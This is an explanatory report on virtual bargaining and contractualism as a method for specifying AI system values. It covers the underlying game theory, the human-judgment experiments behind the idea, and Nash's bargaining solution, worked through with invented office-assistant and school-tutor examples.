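# Virtual bargaining as a way to specify the values of AI systems

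## What does it mean to set an AI system's values by virtual bargaining?

Virtual bargaining means working out what the affected parties would agree to if they could negotiate, then acting on that agreement. Misyak and Chater (2014) set it out in *Virtual bargaining* as a theory of how people coordinate. Psychologists later used it to explain moral judgments. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* as one of several ways for AI systems to decide what to do when the people they affect want different things. The proposal is part of value specification, which means deciding and stating what an AI system should aim for and which limits it should keep.

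Suppose a company gives one AI assistant to a team of six people and their manager. It helps all seven write, plan and keep track of deadlines. One team member tells it that his report will be late and that he has slept badly since his divorce. The manager then asks the assistant how he is getting on. She wants early warning of delays, and the staff want to use the assistant without feeling watched. The assistant cannot stay neutral, because a full answer serves the manager and even a refusal serves the staff. If nobody deliberately chooses a standard (a rule or policy for how the assistant behaves), its response will depend on whatever habits the model picked up in training.

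The usual goals proposed for AI systems do not settle the case. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling argue that two of them, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when several parties are involved. Here the manager and the employee both have intentions, and helping one harms the other. The problem grows with the stakes, and *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) raises it for a robot with several owners and for an AI system that several nations build together.

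### The procedure

Applied to the office, virtual bargaining has five steps.

1. List the parties, meaning the people or groups whose interests count in the bargain. The manager and the six staff are obvious candidates. The client who is waiting for the late report is a less obvious one.
2. List the possible standards. The assistant could answer all of the manager's questions about the staff, or none, or only those about delays. The instructions that Levine and colleagues wrote for language models ask for solutions that nobody has mentioned yet, since one of these may suit everybody better.
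3. Describe what each party wants, and what each gets if there is no agreement. Game theorists call the second item the disagreement point; a plainer word is the fallback. In the office, the fallback might be that the company withdraws the assistant. For the owners in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* it is a separate AI system for each party, which between households could mean quarrelling robots and between states an arms race.
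4. Compute or simulate the bargain. To compute it, an analyst puts numbers on the outcomes and applies a formula. To simulate it, a language model reasons through the negotiation, or several models each speak for one party.
5. Turn the result into a rule, a training signal or a single decision.

Levine and colleagues spell out three of these steps in their instructions: identify the stakeholders, identify the possible actions, and run the negotiation. They don't separate out the third step in the list above, so the model fills in what each person wants and stands to lose as part of the simulation. It is better to keep that step separate, because a mistake there will spoil the result even if the bargaining goes well.

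The last step matters because a rule takes little computation to apply, but cases will arise that were not considered in the bargain. Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If every affected neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, the ban no longer serves the people it protects, and a system that understood its purpose could allow an exception. A system that bargains afresh over each case avoids this difficulty, but it needs more computation and its behaviour is less predictable.

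### The basic concepts

Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The numbers in the table below are invented for the office case.

| Standard for the manager's questions | Manager's utility | Utility of each staff member | Manager's gain | Gain of each staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement: the company withdraws the assistant | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
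| Answer everything | 10 | 1 | 8 | −2 |
| Answer nothing | 3 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Report delays at once, keep personal remarks private | 7 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Report delays once a month, keep personal remarks private | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

*Utility* is a number that represents how much a party prefers an outcome. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. The table shows that a staff member likes "answer nothing" (9) a little better than "report delays at once" (8), but his 8 can't be compared with the manager's 7 unless somebody supplies a common scale.

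A party's *gain* is its utility under an agreement minus its utility at the fallback. If the assistant answers everything, each staff member has a utility of 1, compared with 3 without any assistant. His gain is −2, so no staff member with a free choice would sign the agreement.

An agreement is *Pareto efficient* when no other agreement would help one party without hurting another. The monthly report is not efficient, because everyone prefers the immediate one. But efficiency is a weak requirement. Even "Answer everything" meets it, since any change would make the manager worse off.

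Choosing among the remaining agreements requires a *solution rule*. The best known, from the mathematician John Nash, is to multiply all the parties' gains together and pick the agreement with the largest product. With seven parties, the product is 78,125 for reporting delays at once and 46,656 for answering nothing, so Nash's rule favors reporting at once.

A different idea named after Nash is the *Nash equilibrium*, in which no party can do better by changing only its own action. Misyak and Chater illustrate it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. People may therefore all break an agreement that they all like. In the office,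 for example, staff who know that personal remarks stay private could start to describe every delay as a personal matter.

*Contractualism* is the family of moral theories that base right action on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. A contractualist would object to the manager reading the divorce remark, because the staff would not have agreed to it on fair terms. Some philosophers reserve the word for theories about what nobody could reasonably reject, and call theories about deals between self-interested people contractarian. Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, use it for both, as this report does. The AI proposal takes mutual benefit as its working aim, which means each person should expect to do better inside the agreement than with their best outside option. The agreement must also be free of deception, manipulation and coercion.

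### Three ideas that share a name

In psychology, virtual bargaining is a claim about how people think. Misyak and Chater hold that people who cannot talk to each other choose what to do by asking what they would agree to if they could. Experiments can count for or against this claim.

A formula for a fair or likely agreement, such as Nash's product of gains, is mathematics, not a theory of how people think. Misyak and Chater provisionally use Nash's formula to measure how good an imagined bargain is, but an economist can use it without any interest in psychology.

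The design proposal, which is the newest of the three and the subject of most of what follows, is that an AI system's behaviour should depend on the agreement that the affected people would reach. Virtual bargaining also has other uses in AI research. In *How could we make a social robot?*, Chater (2023) argues that a machine would need virtual bargaining to cooperate and communicate with people at all, much as two colleagues understand each other's gestures across a crowded room. The paper treats it as a social skill and hardly discusses whose values the robot should serve.

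Support for one of these ideas does not carry over to the others. People might coordinate by imagining what they would agree to, even if a language model is bad at imagining such agreements. A formula may follow from attractive axioms but be useless to a developer who cannot find out what the parties want.

### Predicted and ideal agreement

"What the parties would agree to" can mean a prediction of what the actual parties would sign if they met, given their tempers, habits and standing with one another. It can also mean the agreement that ideal bargainers in their position should reach, with full information and as much time as they wanted.

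What people would agree to in a real meeting can differ from what ideal bargainers would agree to. In a real meeting, the staff might accept "answer everything" because the first person to object would look as if he had something to hide. Ideal bargainers would refuse it, since it leaves six of the seven worse off than having no assistant. Levine and colleagues mix the two readings in their instructions to language models. They tell the model to imagine what the bargainers "would actually agree to" if they were present, but also to assume that each has perfect information, unlimited time and unlimited computing power, which no actual negotiator has.

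A forecast of what people would agree to can be tested by having them, or people like them, negotiate and comparing the outcome with the prediction. This can't settle a claim about ideal agreement, because a mismatch may only mean that the people bargained badly. Supporting such a claim requires checking that the result follows from the inputs and the solution rule, and arguing that this rule is the right one. It also helps to ask people what they think of the result. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) did this in *Intuitions of Compromise* for compromises that they generated at random with utilitarian and contractualist methods, using visual aids so that participants did not have to compare columns of figures. Levine and colleagues tested language models against answers that the researchers themselves had fixed by asking which choice brought mutual benefit. A high score is evidence that a model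 can apply the ideal to clear cases, but not that real people would accept the agreement.

In simple settings, the two readings may nearly coincide. Levine, Chater and colleagues cite experiments in which people dividing resources arrive at splits close to the Nash solution and consider them fair. There is less reason to expect the readings to coincide in other settings. Chater points out that status, reputation, precedent and all kinds of background knowledge can affect a real negotiation, and concludes that formal theories of bargaining will have limited use in predicting everyday agreements.

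An accurate forecast is not always a good standard either. Levine, Chater and colleagues describe a worker who accepts very low pay and very poor conditions because there is no better option. Bargaining theory predicts the deal, and both sides do better than they would without it, yet many people think it is wrong. Idealizing the bargainers does not solve this, because a fully informed worker would still have no better option. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest centring the approach on impartial deliberation, which moves it further from forecasting what people would sign.

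### Other ways to choose a standard

The obvious alternative is to hold a real negotiation. Levine and colleagues would reserve this for new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement. They mention citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the public deliberates on a policy. An office assistant faces too many small conflicts for people to meet about each one.

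Voting takes less work, but a ballot records only each person's first choice. In the office, all six staff would vote for "answer nothing" and defeat the manager six to one. The result wouldn't reflect how little the staff would give up by reporting delays, or how much the manager would gain.

Averaging does register strength of preference. If we treat the utilities in the table as ratings on a common scale, "answer nothing" averages 8.1 across the seven people and "report delays at once" averages 7.9, so the average agrees with the vote. The product of gains favors "report delays at once" because it penalizes an agreement that leaves any one party with almost nothing. Levine, Chater and colleagues give a more extreme example. Two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. The total is largest, at $20, if the second person takes all ten, but the first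 has no reason to agree to that. The Nash solution gives them five each, for a total of $15. Whether this is an advantage depends on one's view of morality. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total benefit, could fairly object that it wastes $5 of value.

Developers usually decide an AI system's values themselves. According to *Bargaining Over Bias*, a proposal for negotiating the fairness settings of AI systems, designers almost always choose those settings alone. Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles, can work the same way if the developer writes the list. Leaving the choice to the developer is quick and makes clear who is responsible, but contractualists object that it lets one party impose its view on everyone else. Virtual bargaining only partly answers this objection, because someone still has to choose the parties, the candidate standards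 and the fallback. A developer who controls those three inputs can largely control the outcome.

For now the method is a research proposal. Levine and colleagues tested it by prompting existing models and discuss its use in training only as future work. *Bargaining Over Bias* relies on simulations with 20 artificial stakeholders. *Contractual AI*, a related framework for chatbots, has a slow reasoning mode that adds up costs and benefits for all stakeholders, which is closer to averaging than to bargaining. Several of the researchers behind the 2025 proposal work at Google DeepMind, but none of the works named above reports that any developer sets a released model's values this way.

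## How do people use imagined agreements?

Virtual bargaining began as an answer to a problem in game theory. When each person's result depends on what the other does, the standard way to predict their choices is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither person would gain by changing theirs alone. Misyak and Chater argue that many situations have several equilibria, and that this method doesn't show which one to expect. They also argue that it sometimes excludes an outcome that both people would prefer and could safely reach.

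### Choosing between equilibria

The simplest example is a game called Hi-Lo. Two players who cannot talk each choose Hi or Lo. If both choose Hi, each wins £2. If both choose Lo, each wins £1, and if their choices differ they win nothing. In experiments almost everyone chooses Hi. But both choosing Lo is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to choose Lo would win nothing by choosing Hi. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses at random, with a two-thirds chance of Lo. Against such a partner, Hi wins £2 one time in three and Lo wins £1 two times in three. Both average 67p, so neither player has a reason to change.

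Looking for the best reply does not help the players, because Hi is the best reply only if the partner picks Hi, and the partner faces the same question. On Misyak and Chater's theory, the players instead work out what they would agree to do if they could bargain, which is obviously to pick Hi. Each knows this and knows that the other knows it, so they can act on the agreement without making it.

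Players could also arrive at Hi by choosing the largest total payoff. To separate this explanation from virtual bargaining, Misyak and Chater describe a game in which the players can coordinate on payoffs of either (10, 1) or (5, 5). The total is larger for (10, 1), but real bargainers would choose (5, 5), because the second player would never accept 1 while the first took 10. If a failure to coordinate pays nothing, Nash's product of gains is also higher for (5, 5), at 25 against 10. If the players could share their winnings afterwards and trusted each other to do so, they would instead choose (10, 1) and divide the 11. Misyak and Chater offer this game as an appeal to intuition and did not run it as an experiment.

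Payoffs do not always determine what people would agree on. Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same make of car. The prize is the same for every make, but if both people think of Ford first, it is the natural one to agree on. Here the imagined agreement depends on how the two people's memories work, and on their memories working alike.

### The Boobytrap game

Misyak and Chater invented a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that equilibrium reasoning can miss a good outcome. Besides cooperating or defecting, each player can choose "boobytrap", which works like cooperating except that it lowers the player's own payoff by 1 unit and severely punishes a partner who defects. The table shows a player's own payoff for each combination of moves.

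| Own move | Partner cooperates | Partner plays boobytrap | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Boobytrap | 29 | 29 | 9 |
| Defect | 40 | −100 | 20 |

By the usual reasoning, a player who cares only about their own payoff will never choose the trap, because it yields 1 less than cooperating whatever the partner does. Both players can work this out, which leaves them with the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting then yields more than cooperating, whichever of the two remaining moves the partner makes, so the game's only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 20 each.

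If the players could talk, they would look for a better outcome. Mutual cooperation gives each player 30, but neither could rely on the other to stick to it, because a player who defects gets 40 and leaves the partner with 10. Mutual boobytrap gives each 29 and removes the temptation to defect, because a player who defects against a boobytrap gets −100.

The outcome (29, 29) is still not a Nash equilibrium. A player who expects the partner to set a trap can get 30 instead of 29 by cooperating instead of setting a trap too, which saves a point. This doesn't harm the partner, who still gets 29. Misyak and Chater base their theory on the requirement that an agreement be *non-exploitable*, which means that no party can profit at another's expense by departing from it. Every Nash equilibrium meets this requirement, since no party can profit by departing from an equilibrium alone. Some other outcomes,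 including (29, 29), meet it too.

According to the theory, players choose the non-exploitable agreement with the largest product of gains. If mutual defection is the fallback, each player gains 9 from mutual boobytrap, so the product is 81. Neither player gains anything from mutual defection, so its product is zero.

The players can do slightly better by setting the trap only some of the time. Suppose that each cooperates with probability *p* and plays boobytrap otherwise. A partner who defects gets 40 with probability *p* and −100 with probability 1 − *p*, which averages

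40*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 140*p* − 100.

A partner who cooperates always gets 30, so defecting is worse when 140*p* − 100 is less than 30, that is, when *p* is less than 13/14. Each player therefore needs to set the trap just over one time in 14, or about 7% of the time. Setting it this rarely lowers each player's average only slightly, to about 29.93, and the product of gains rises from 81 to almost 99.

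Without the trap, the theory does not predict cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Either player could exploit a promise to cooperate, so mutual defection is the best remaining agreement. Misyak and Chater accept that virtual bargaining does not directly explain why people so often cooperate when they play the game only once.

### How students played it

Misyak and Chater tested the game on 18 students at the University of Warwick in a single session. Each student played 80 rounds of smaller versions of the game, with some of the moves left out, and then 10 rounds of the full game. In each round, the computer matched them with a new anonymous partner and then showed them the result. One randomly drawn round determined a bonus of up to £7. The percentages below are shares of choices, not of people.

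| Situation | Cooperate | Boobytrap | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, no trap available | 7.5% | – | 92.5% |
| Player can cooperate or defect, partner can set a trap | 86.1% | – | 13.9% |
| Player can cooperate or set a trap, partner can defect | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Full game | 69.4% | 21.7% | 8.9% |

The students paired off 90 times in the full game. In 74 of these pairings both players either cooperated or set a trap. Mutual defection, the only equilibrium, never occurred.

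Because traps were common, the low rate of defection is easy to explain. Against partners who played as these students did, a defector would have averaged about 8 and a cooperator about 28, so even a selfish player would have cooperated. It is harder to explain why anyone gave up some of their own payoff to set a trap. Virtual bargaining gives a reason, but it does not fit the data closely, since the students set traps three to four and a half times as often as the best agreement requires.

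Misyak and Chater discuss two rival explanations. Some players may set traps because they enjoy seeing a partner do worse than themselves. If so, they should set just as many when a coin toss decides the partner's move. Virtual bargaining predicts fewer, because there is then no partner's choice for an agreement to govern. Or players may choose partly at random, picking better-paying moves more often but not always. This could produce some traps, but never more traps than cooperation, because cooperating always pays more. A weaker trap, which leaves the defector with 25 instead of −100, would distinguish this explanation from virtual bargaining. By the same algebra as before, players would have to set it more than two-thirds of the time to deter anyone. Misyak and Chater left both tests to later research.

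A third explanation is that setting a trap early on might have taught future partners not to defect, since the students changed partners but stayed in the same group of 18 for 90 rounds. Even a selfish player could gain more from this than they lost by setting the trap. With so small a sample, the experiment is best read as a demonstration that people can find the non-exploitable outcome, and as weak evidence about how they find it.

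### Common ground and team reasoning

In *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022) describe the same difficulty in ordinary life. An author hands a friend a copy of her latest book. He should thank her warmly and keep it if it is a present, but admire it and give it back if she is only showing it to him. To know which, he has to work out how she expects him to take the gesture, but that depends on her guess about what he will think, so each is trying to predict the other's prediction.

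The author might hold the book out casually to hint that it is not a present, but the hint only works if both people understand the gesture in the same way. Yet people handle such moments without much trouble. Chater and colleagues conclude that each person asks what the two of them would agree the gesture meant, and that both can expect to reach the same answer.

To work out what they would agree to, two people need *common ground*, meaning information that both have, that both know the other has, and so on. Suppose an author hands a man a copy of her book just after mentioning that it is her last. They would agree that she is showing him the book, and each can count on the other to see this. If she alone knew it was her last copy, he could not take that into account, and he might reasonably think the book was a gift and keep it.

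An older theory, called team reasoning, also starts from the idea that people sometimes ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?". In Hi-Lo, the answer is obviously Hi. Chater and colleagues agree that people need some form of "we" reasoning, but they ask how the group comes to have aims of its own. A football team wants to win, but a buyer and a seller have no such common aim. Chater and colleagues answer that a group's aims come from the bargain its members would strike.

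The two theories can therefore predict different choices. Given a choice between payoffs of (10, 1) and (5, 5), a team that wants the highest total would take (10, 1), while virtual bargainers could agree on (5, 5). Virtual bargaining can also work between opponents. In the Boobytrap game, the players have no common aim and each would exploit the other if it were safe, but there is still an agreement that suits them both.

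People don't need to imagine an agreement in every encounter. Chater and colleagues point out that tennis players have to agree on when to play and how to warm up, but during a rally each tries to hide what they will do next. People also get many rules from their culture and can follow them without working them out afresh.

### Breaking a rule when the owner would agree

The studies so far are about coordination. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked whether people use the same kind of thinking in moral judgment, particularly to decide when someone may break a rule. Their participants, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, read about a man called Hank. A rich stranger at his door offers him money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the neighbour's house blue, and Hank has to decide on the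 spot. This would break the rule against interfering with other people's property, but the neighbour might well have agreed to it for a million dollars.

Levine and colleagues chose an outlandish story because participants had probably never met such a case and so could not just repeat a judgment they already held. The researchers compared five explanations of how participants might reach their judgments, which predict different patterns of answers.

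| How people might judge | Does a larger offer make the act more acceptable? | Does worse damage make it less acceptable? | What does Hank owe the neighbour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule against touching another's property | No | No | No clear prediction |
| Lenient rule that weighs the damage | No | Yes | No clear prediction |
| Greatest total benefit | Yes | Yes | Any amount, or half if money matters more to whoever has less |
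| Hank's own preferences, including some care for his neighbour | Yes | Yes | Compensation for the damage |
| What the two would agree to | Yes | Yes | Compensation for the damage, or half the money |

In the first study, 360 participants each saw one offer and judged ten kinds of damage to the neighbour's property, from painting the mailbox to demolishing the house. Five conditions used sums from $100 to $1 million, and in a sixth the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son instead of offering money. A separate group of 100 people estimated how much Hank would want for letting the stranger do each thing to Hank's own property. Levine and colleagues used these estimates to approximate what the neighbour would demand.

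More people accepted the act when the offer was larger, and fewer did when the neighbour would demand more compensation. In a regression on the logarithms of the two amounts, the coefficients were 0.136 for the offer and −0.212 for the compensation, and both effects are very unlikely to be due to chance. The overall pattern therefore counts against both rule-based explanations. But 59.7% of the participants rejected every case they saw, as a strict rule requires, so the agreement model describes only a minority. Both effects remained when Levine and colleagues analysed only the people who had not rejected everything.

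The question about payment helped to distinguish between the remaining explanations. Many participants said Hank should give the neighbour half the money. Among the others, when the offer was large enough to cover the damage, the typical payment followed the compensation the neighbour would want. When the offer was too small, many said Hank should hand over all of it. An agreement could explain all these answers, because the neighbour might accept enough to repair the damage, or might insist on an equal share of a deal that needs his consent. Neither total benefit nor Hank's preferences could explain the whole pattern alone, but a combination might.

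The second study tested that mixture. Hank now picks a stranger called Steve from the phone book and can earn $1 million by painting Steve's house. He has also read about Carol, another stranger, whose house somebody repainted by accident. If people wanted Hank to do the most good, they should tell him to give the money to charity. If they wanted him to act on a general concern for others, Carol should have as strong a claim as Steve. Of the 163 people who passed the comprehension checks, 42.3% said Hank should accept the offer and give some of the money to Steve alone, while 41.7% said he should refuse it. Nobody chose Carol alone, and only 1.8% chose charity. Counting those who would pay both, 86 people gave Steve a share and 17 gave Carol one.

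This is the best evidence in the series that people care about the agreement of the person whose property Hank alters. But a rule that people should compensate those they harm would also favour Steve, because Hank would be wronging him and not Carol. That rule does not explain why many participants in the first study asked for half the money, which was usually far more than the damage was worth.

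The last two studies varied the neighbour's character. Some participants read that he was very reasonable and would probably agree to have his house painted, especially if it left him better off. Others read that he was very unreasonable and would probably refuse even if he would benefit. Participants were more likely to tell Hank to accept and share the money if the neighbour was reasonable. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for significance in the first study, which had 145 participants (*p* = 0.055), but it was clear when Levine and colleagues repeated the study with 582.

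Participants seem to consider what this particular neighbour would say, rather than what an idealized, fully rational person would say in his place. But participants learned from the story whether he would probably agree, so the result can't show that people work out someone's consent by imagining a negotiation. It does show that expected consent affects moral judgment.

The people who refused every offer are also hard to interpret. They may believe that a rule must be followed whatever the offer, or that respect for rules in general is worth more than the money. Or they may have imagined an outraged neighbour whom no payment would satisfy, which would make them virtual bargainers. Levine and colleagues suggest telling them that the neighbour would be happy with the deal but is out of town. Anyone who then changes their mind was thinking about the neighbour's agreement, while a strict rule-follower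 should still say no.

### Evidence beyond Hank

Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun looked for contractualist thinking in a wider set of situations in *Contractualist tendencies and reasoning in moral judgment and decision making* (2024). They ran five preregistered online experiments with 3,636 participants. They devised a new game in which contractualism, consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and deontology (which judges them by duties and rules) recommend different choices, and paid participants according to what they chose. Concerns about agreement, consent and mutual interest strongly influenced participants' decisions, and also affected moral judgments in three other settings.

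These experiments strengthen the case because the participants had money at stake, unlike the people who judged Hank, and because the findings do not depend on one unusual story about a painted house. But a person can give weight to consent without imagining a bargain.

*Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a later review (Le Pargneux, 2025), distinguishes virtual bargaining from two other forms of contractualist reasoning. In "we" reasoning, people ask what they should do together. In universalization, they ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Le Pargneux concludes that all three can play a part in moral judgment in a variety of contexts. An employee who wonders whether to hand in a report late could imagine asking her supervisor, think about what would be best for the team, or consider what would happen if everyone handed in reports late. She would often reach the same answer each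 way, so it is hard to tell from her answer which form of reasoning she used.

### Do people really simulate a bargain?

In June 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on resource-rational contractualism, the broader theory that people approximate ideal agreements using methods that take less effort. One of them, *Moral cognition is contractualist, but does not work by simulating a bargaining process*, accepts that moral thinking is about agreement but disputes the mechanism.

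People can make the judgments a bargain would produce without imagining the bargain. A driver who lets others merge in turn follows a practice that everyone on the road would probably agree to, but she does not imagine negotiating it. She may have learned it from others. Human beings may also have evolved a sense of fairness that produces the same judgments as a bargain would. Le Pargneux describes a theory on which natural selection shaped the moral sense to find arrangements that benefit everyone involved. On that view, a person could feel that half the money is fair in Hank's case without imagining a negotiation.

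The experiments don't show which of these possibilities is right, because they record what people chose or judged and not the steps that led there. Misyak and Chater say that their theory predicts behaviour from how good an agreement is, and that the mental process remains to be explained. To test for simulation, researchers could ask people to think aloud, or check whether judgments change when a distracting task makes it hard to imagine another person's replies. They could also look for cases in which a step-by-step negotiation would lead to a different outcome than a quick sense of fairness.

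In *Resource-rational contractualism*, the article under discussion, Levine and colleagues treat mental simulation as one substitute for a real negotiation, alongside rules and other standards that people can reuse. They never claimed that people simulate a bargain every time, and they acknowledge that biological or cultural evolution can produce mutually beneficial norms without anybody reasoning about them. If the commentary is right, their theory loses one of its mechanisms but could keep the rest. The loss would be more serious for virtual bargaining as an account of how people think.

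In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues reply that the commentaries help clarify the theory's limits and offer a starting point for revising it. The dispute over simulation is still open, and resolving it needs new experiments more than further argument.

Other commentators doubt that people would be good at simulating a bargain even if they tried. People tend to see themselves as objective and expect others to share their view, so they may imagine agreements that the other side would reject. The experiments with Hank cannot detect this mistake, because they included no real neighbour who could accept or reject the agreement.

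Researchers also disagree about how much of morality agreement explains. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the theory has trouble with a larger number of everyday judgments than Levine and colleagues admit, including judgments about animals and people not yet born, who cannot take part in a negotiation. Lloyd adds that theories based on rules or consequences can explain more than Levine and colleagues allow. The Hank studies partly answer this second point, because they compared agreement with specific rival explanations. But they did so only in a case designed to bring out thinking about agreement, and even there about six in ten people answered as a strict rule-follower would.

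### From human judgment to AI systems

Many people seem to treat another person's likely agreement as a reason to make an exception to a rule. People can also coordinate on outcomes that standard equilibrium reasoning excludes. In their 2024 article, Levine and colleagues suggest that a computational version of contractualism might give AI systems some of the flexibility of human moral thinking. None of their experiments involved an AI system, and for several reasons the findings do not carry over to AI systems.

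The most important limitation is that the researchers studied whether people approve of acting on an imagined agreement, not whether they imagine it correctly. For an AI system, correctness matters most. Suppose the office assistant passes on news of a delay because it predicts the staff would agree to this. If the prediction is wrong, the staff member who confided in it loses his privacy because of an agreement he would have refused.

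People too can be wrong about what others would agree to, sometimes out of self-interest. Levine and colleagues give the example of a man who persuades himself that his neighbour would like bleach on the lawn because the neighbour never cared for it. Similarly, a company that profits from an AI system could convince itself that users would agree to whatever suits the company. Showing that people reason about agreements does not prevent this.

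Another difficulty is that imagined agreements depend on common ground. When two people coordinate this way, each relies on the other to imagine roughly the same agreement. They can do so because they have similar minds and much shared experience, as with the first car that comes to mind. The staff in the office can't assume this about the assistant. It might settle on a standard that seems sensible in the abstract but that none of them expects, and they would not know what was safe to tell it. The assistant could remove much of this uncertainty by stating its standard openly, but the staff would then be relying on an announced rule rather than an imagined agreement.

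The experiments were also much simpler than most decisions about an AI system's behaviour. Hank's case has two parties and one sum of money, and the outcome doesn't affect how the neighbours treat each other later. Levine and colleagues suspect that virtual bargaining as they describe it only works for small groups, and that larger cases call for shortcuts such as universalization. The office already has seven parties, and what the assistant does this week will affect what the staff tell it next week.

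Even in small cases, people need a way to decide when to follow a rule and when to imagine bargaining, since checking every rule against an imagined negotiation would take the effort that rules are meant to save. Levine and colleagues don't settle how people decide, but they suggest that unusual situations may prompt people to switch from following a rule to bargaining. One of the 2026 commentators proposes that people tend to follow rules in public settings, among strangers, and wherever a failure to coordinate would have serious consequences, as in air traffic control. A widely used AI system deals mostly with strangers, so if the commentator is right, a system that copied human habits could follow fixed rules far more often than it bargained.

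Even a complete account of how people think would not settle how an AI system ought to behave. A developer who wanted a system to imitate the participants in the first Hank study would have to choose between the majority, who rejected every case, and the minority, whose answers followed the likely agreement. Supporters of virtual bargaining have to defend that choice on other grounds, such as better results for the people affected or a moral argument for agreement itself.

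## How is the outcome of a bargain computed?

Anyone who wants an AI system to act on an imagined agreement has to specify which one, because there are usually several that every party would prefer to no agreement. Suppose a school is considering an AI tutor that talks to pupils about their work. The school, the pupils and the parents each count as one party, and if they cannot agree, there will be no tutor. The table gives invented gains, relative to having no tutor, under three standards.

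| Standard for the tutor | School | Pupils | Parents | Sum | Product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass on everything pupils write | 70 | 10 | 40 | 120 | 28,000 | 10 |
| B: report progress weekly and signs of danger at once | 50 | 25 | 35 | 110 | 43,750 | 25 |
| C: report only signs of danger | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 27,000 | 30 |

Everybody gains under all three standards, and all three are Pareto efficient, so neither requirement narrows the choice. A has the highest sum of gains, B has the highest product, and C gives the most to whoever gains least. The solution rule therefore determines what the tutor tells the school, and the developer needs a reason for choosing one rule over another.

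### The formal problem

Game theorists represent a bargain with a set *S* and a fallback *d*. *S* contains all the combinations of utilities that the parties could reach together. Each combination is a vector, which here means a list with one number per party, and *d* is a vector of the same kind. A solution rule takes *S* and *d* and returns one member of *S*. The wording of the standards and the course of the discussion affect the result only through the utilities.

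Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed choosing the vector *u* that maximizes

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ),

where *n* is the number of parties and no party may end up below its fallback. In the table *d* is (0, 0, 0), because the numbers are already gains.

Nash wrote about two people who know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. The formula extends to more parties if nothing happens without everyone's consent, but it does not account for what some of them could do without the others. For example, if the school and the parents could buy a different tutor without asking the pupils, the product of gains would not reflect this extra power.

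### Nash's four axioms

Nash justified the product by writing down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proving that only the product meets them all. Textbooks usually count four of these axioms.

*Efficiency* means that the agreement must be Pareto efficient. This rules out bad choices only among the options the parties have considered. If nobody had thought of standard B, both A and C would still pass.

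*Symmetry* requires the parties to gain equally if swapping their places leaves the set of possible gains unchanged. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill. For an AI standard, it means that no party gets more because it owns the system or complains the loudest. A developer who thinks that some parties should count for more can drop this axiom and raise each party's gain to a power that acts as its weight. In the tutor example, B is still chosen if the school has twice the weight of each other party, but A is chosen if the school has three times the weight.

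*Scale invariance* requires that the choice not depend on the units used to measure anyone's utility. If the numbers 10, 25 and 30 describe the pupils' preferences, then 40, 100 and 120 describe them equally well, and the parties should choose the same standard either way. Nash built this requirement into his definition of utility instead of listing it separately.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that if the parties would choose B from the full list of options, they would still choose B if C were removed. Nash argued that two people who accept a bargain as fair should be willing to agree not to consider some of the others, as long as the fair one stays available. If this condition holds, a developer can leave out standards the parties would not have chosen without changing the outcome. It is the most disputed of the four conditions, and the main rival to Nash's rule does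 not satisfy it.

### Why the set must be convex

Nash's theorem also requires the set of possible agreements to be *convex*, meaning that if two agreements belong to the set, so does every point on the straight line between them. Three separate standards do not form a convex set, but lotteries over them do. If the parties toss a coin between A and C, their expected gains are (50, 20, 35), halfway between the two. Nobody would prefer this coin toss to B, which gives the pupils 25 instead of 20 and the others the same as the toss.

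Lotteries matter more when no single standard gives the parties equal gains. Suppose two parties must choose between one standard with gains of (60, 20) and another with gains of (20, 60). The product is 1,200 for both, so it can't settle the choice, and neither standard gives the equal gains required by symmetry. A coin toss between them gives each party an expected gain of 40, which raises the product to 1,600. Nash accepted such outcomes and noted that a fair bargain might be an agreement to decide by chance who gains.

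Averaging in this way only works if the utilities reflect how the parties feel about risk. The pupils' utility for B (25) is three-quarters of the way from their utility for A (10) to their utility for C (30), so it has to mean that they would be just as happy with B as with a lottery offering a 75% chance of C and a 25% chance of A.

A developer could run a lottery by drawing one standard at the start or by switching between standards on a schedule. Switching would work badly for privacy. A pupil who doesn't know whether the school will see today's conversation may treat every conversation as if it will, so a privacy rule that applies half the time may provide less than half the benefit of one that always applies. If the parties refuse lotteries, the developer can still multiply the parties' gains under each standard and pick the standard with the largest product. But Nash's proof then no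 longer applies, so the axioms alone don't justify this rule.

### Why the axioms lead to the product

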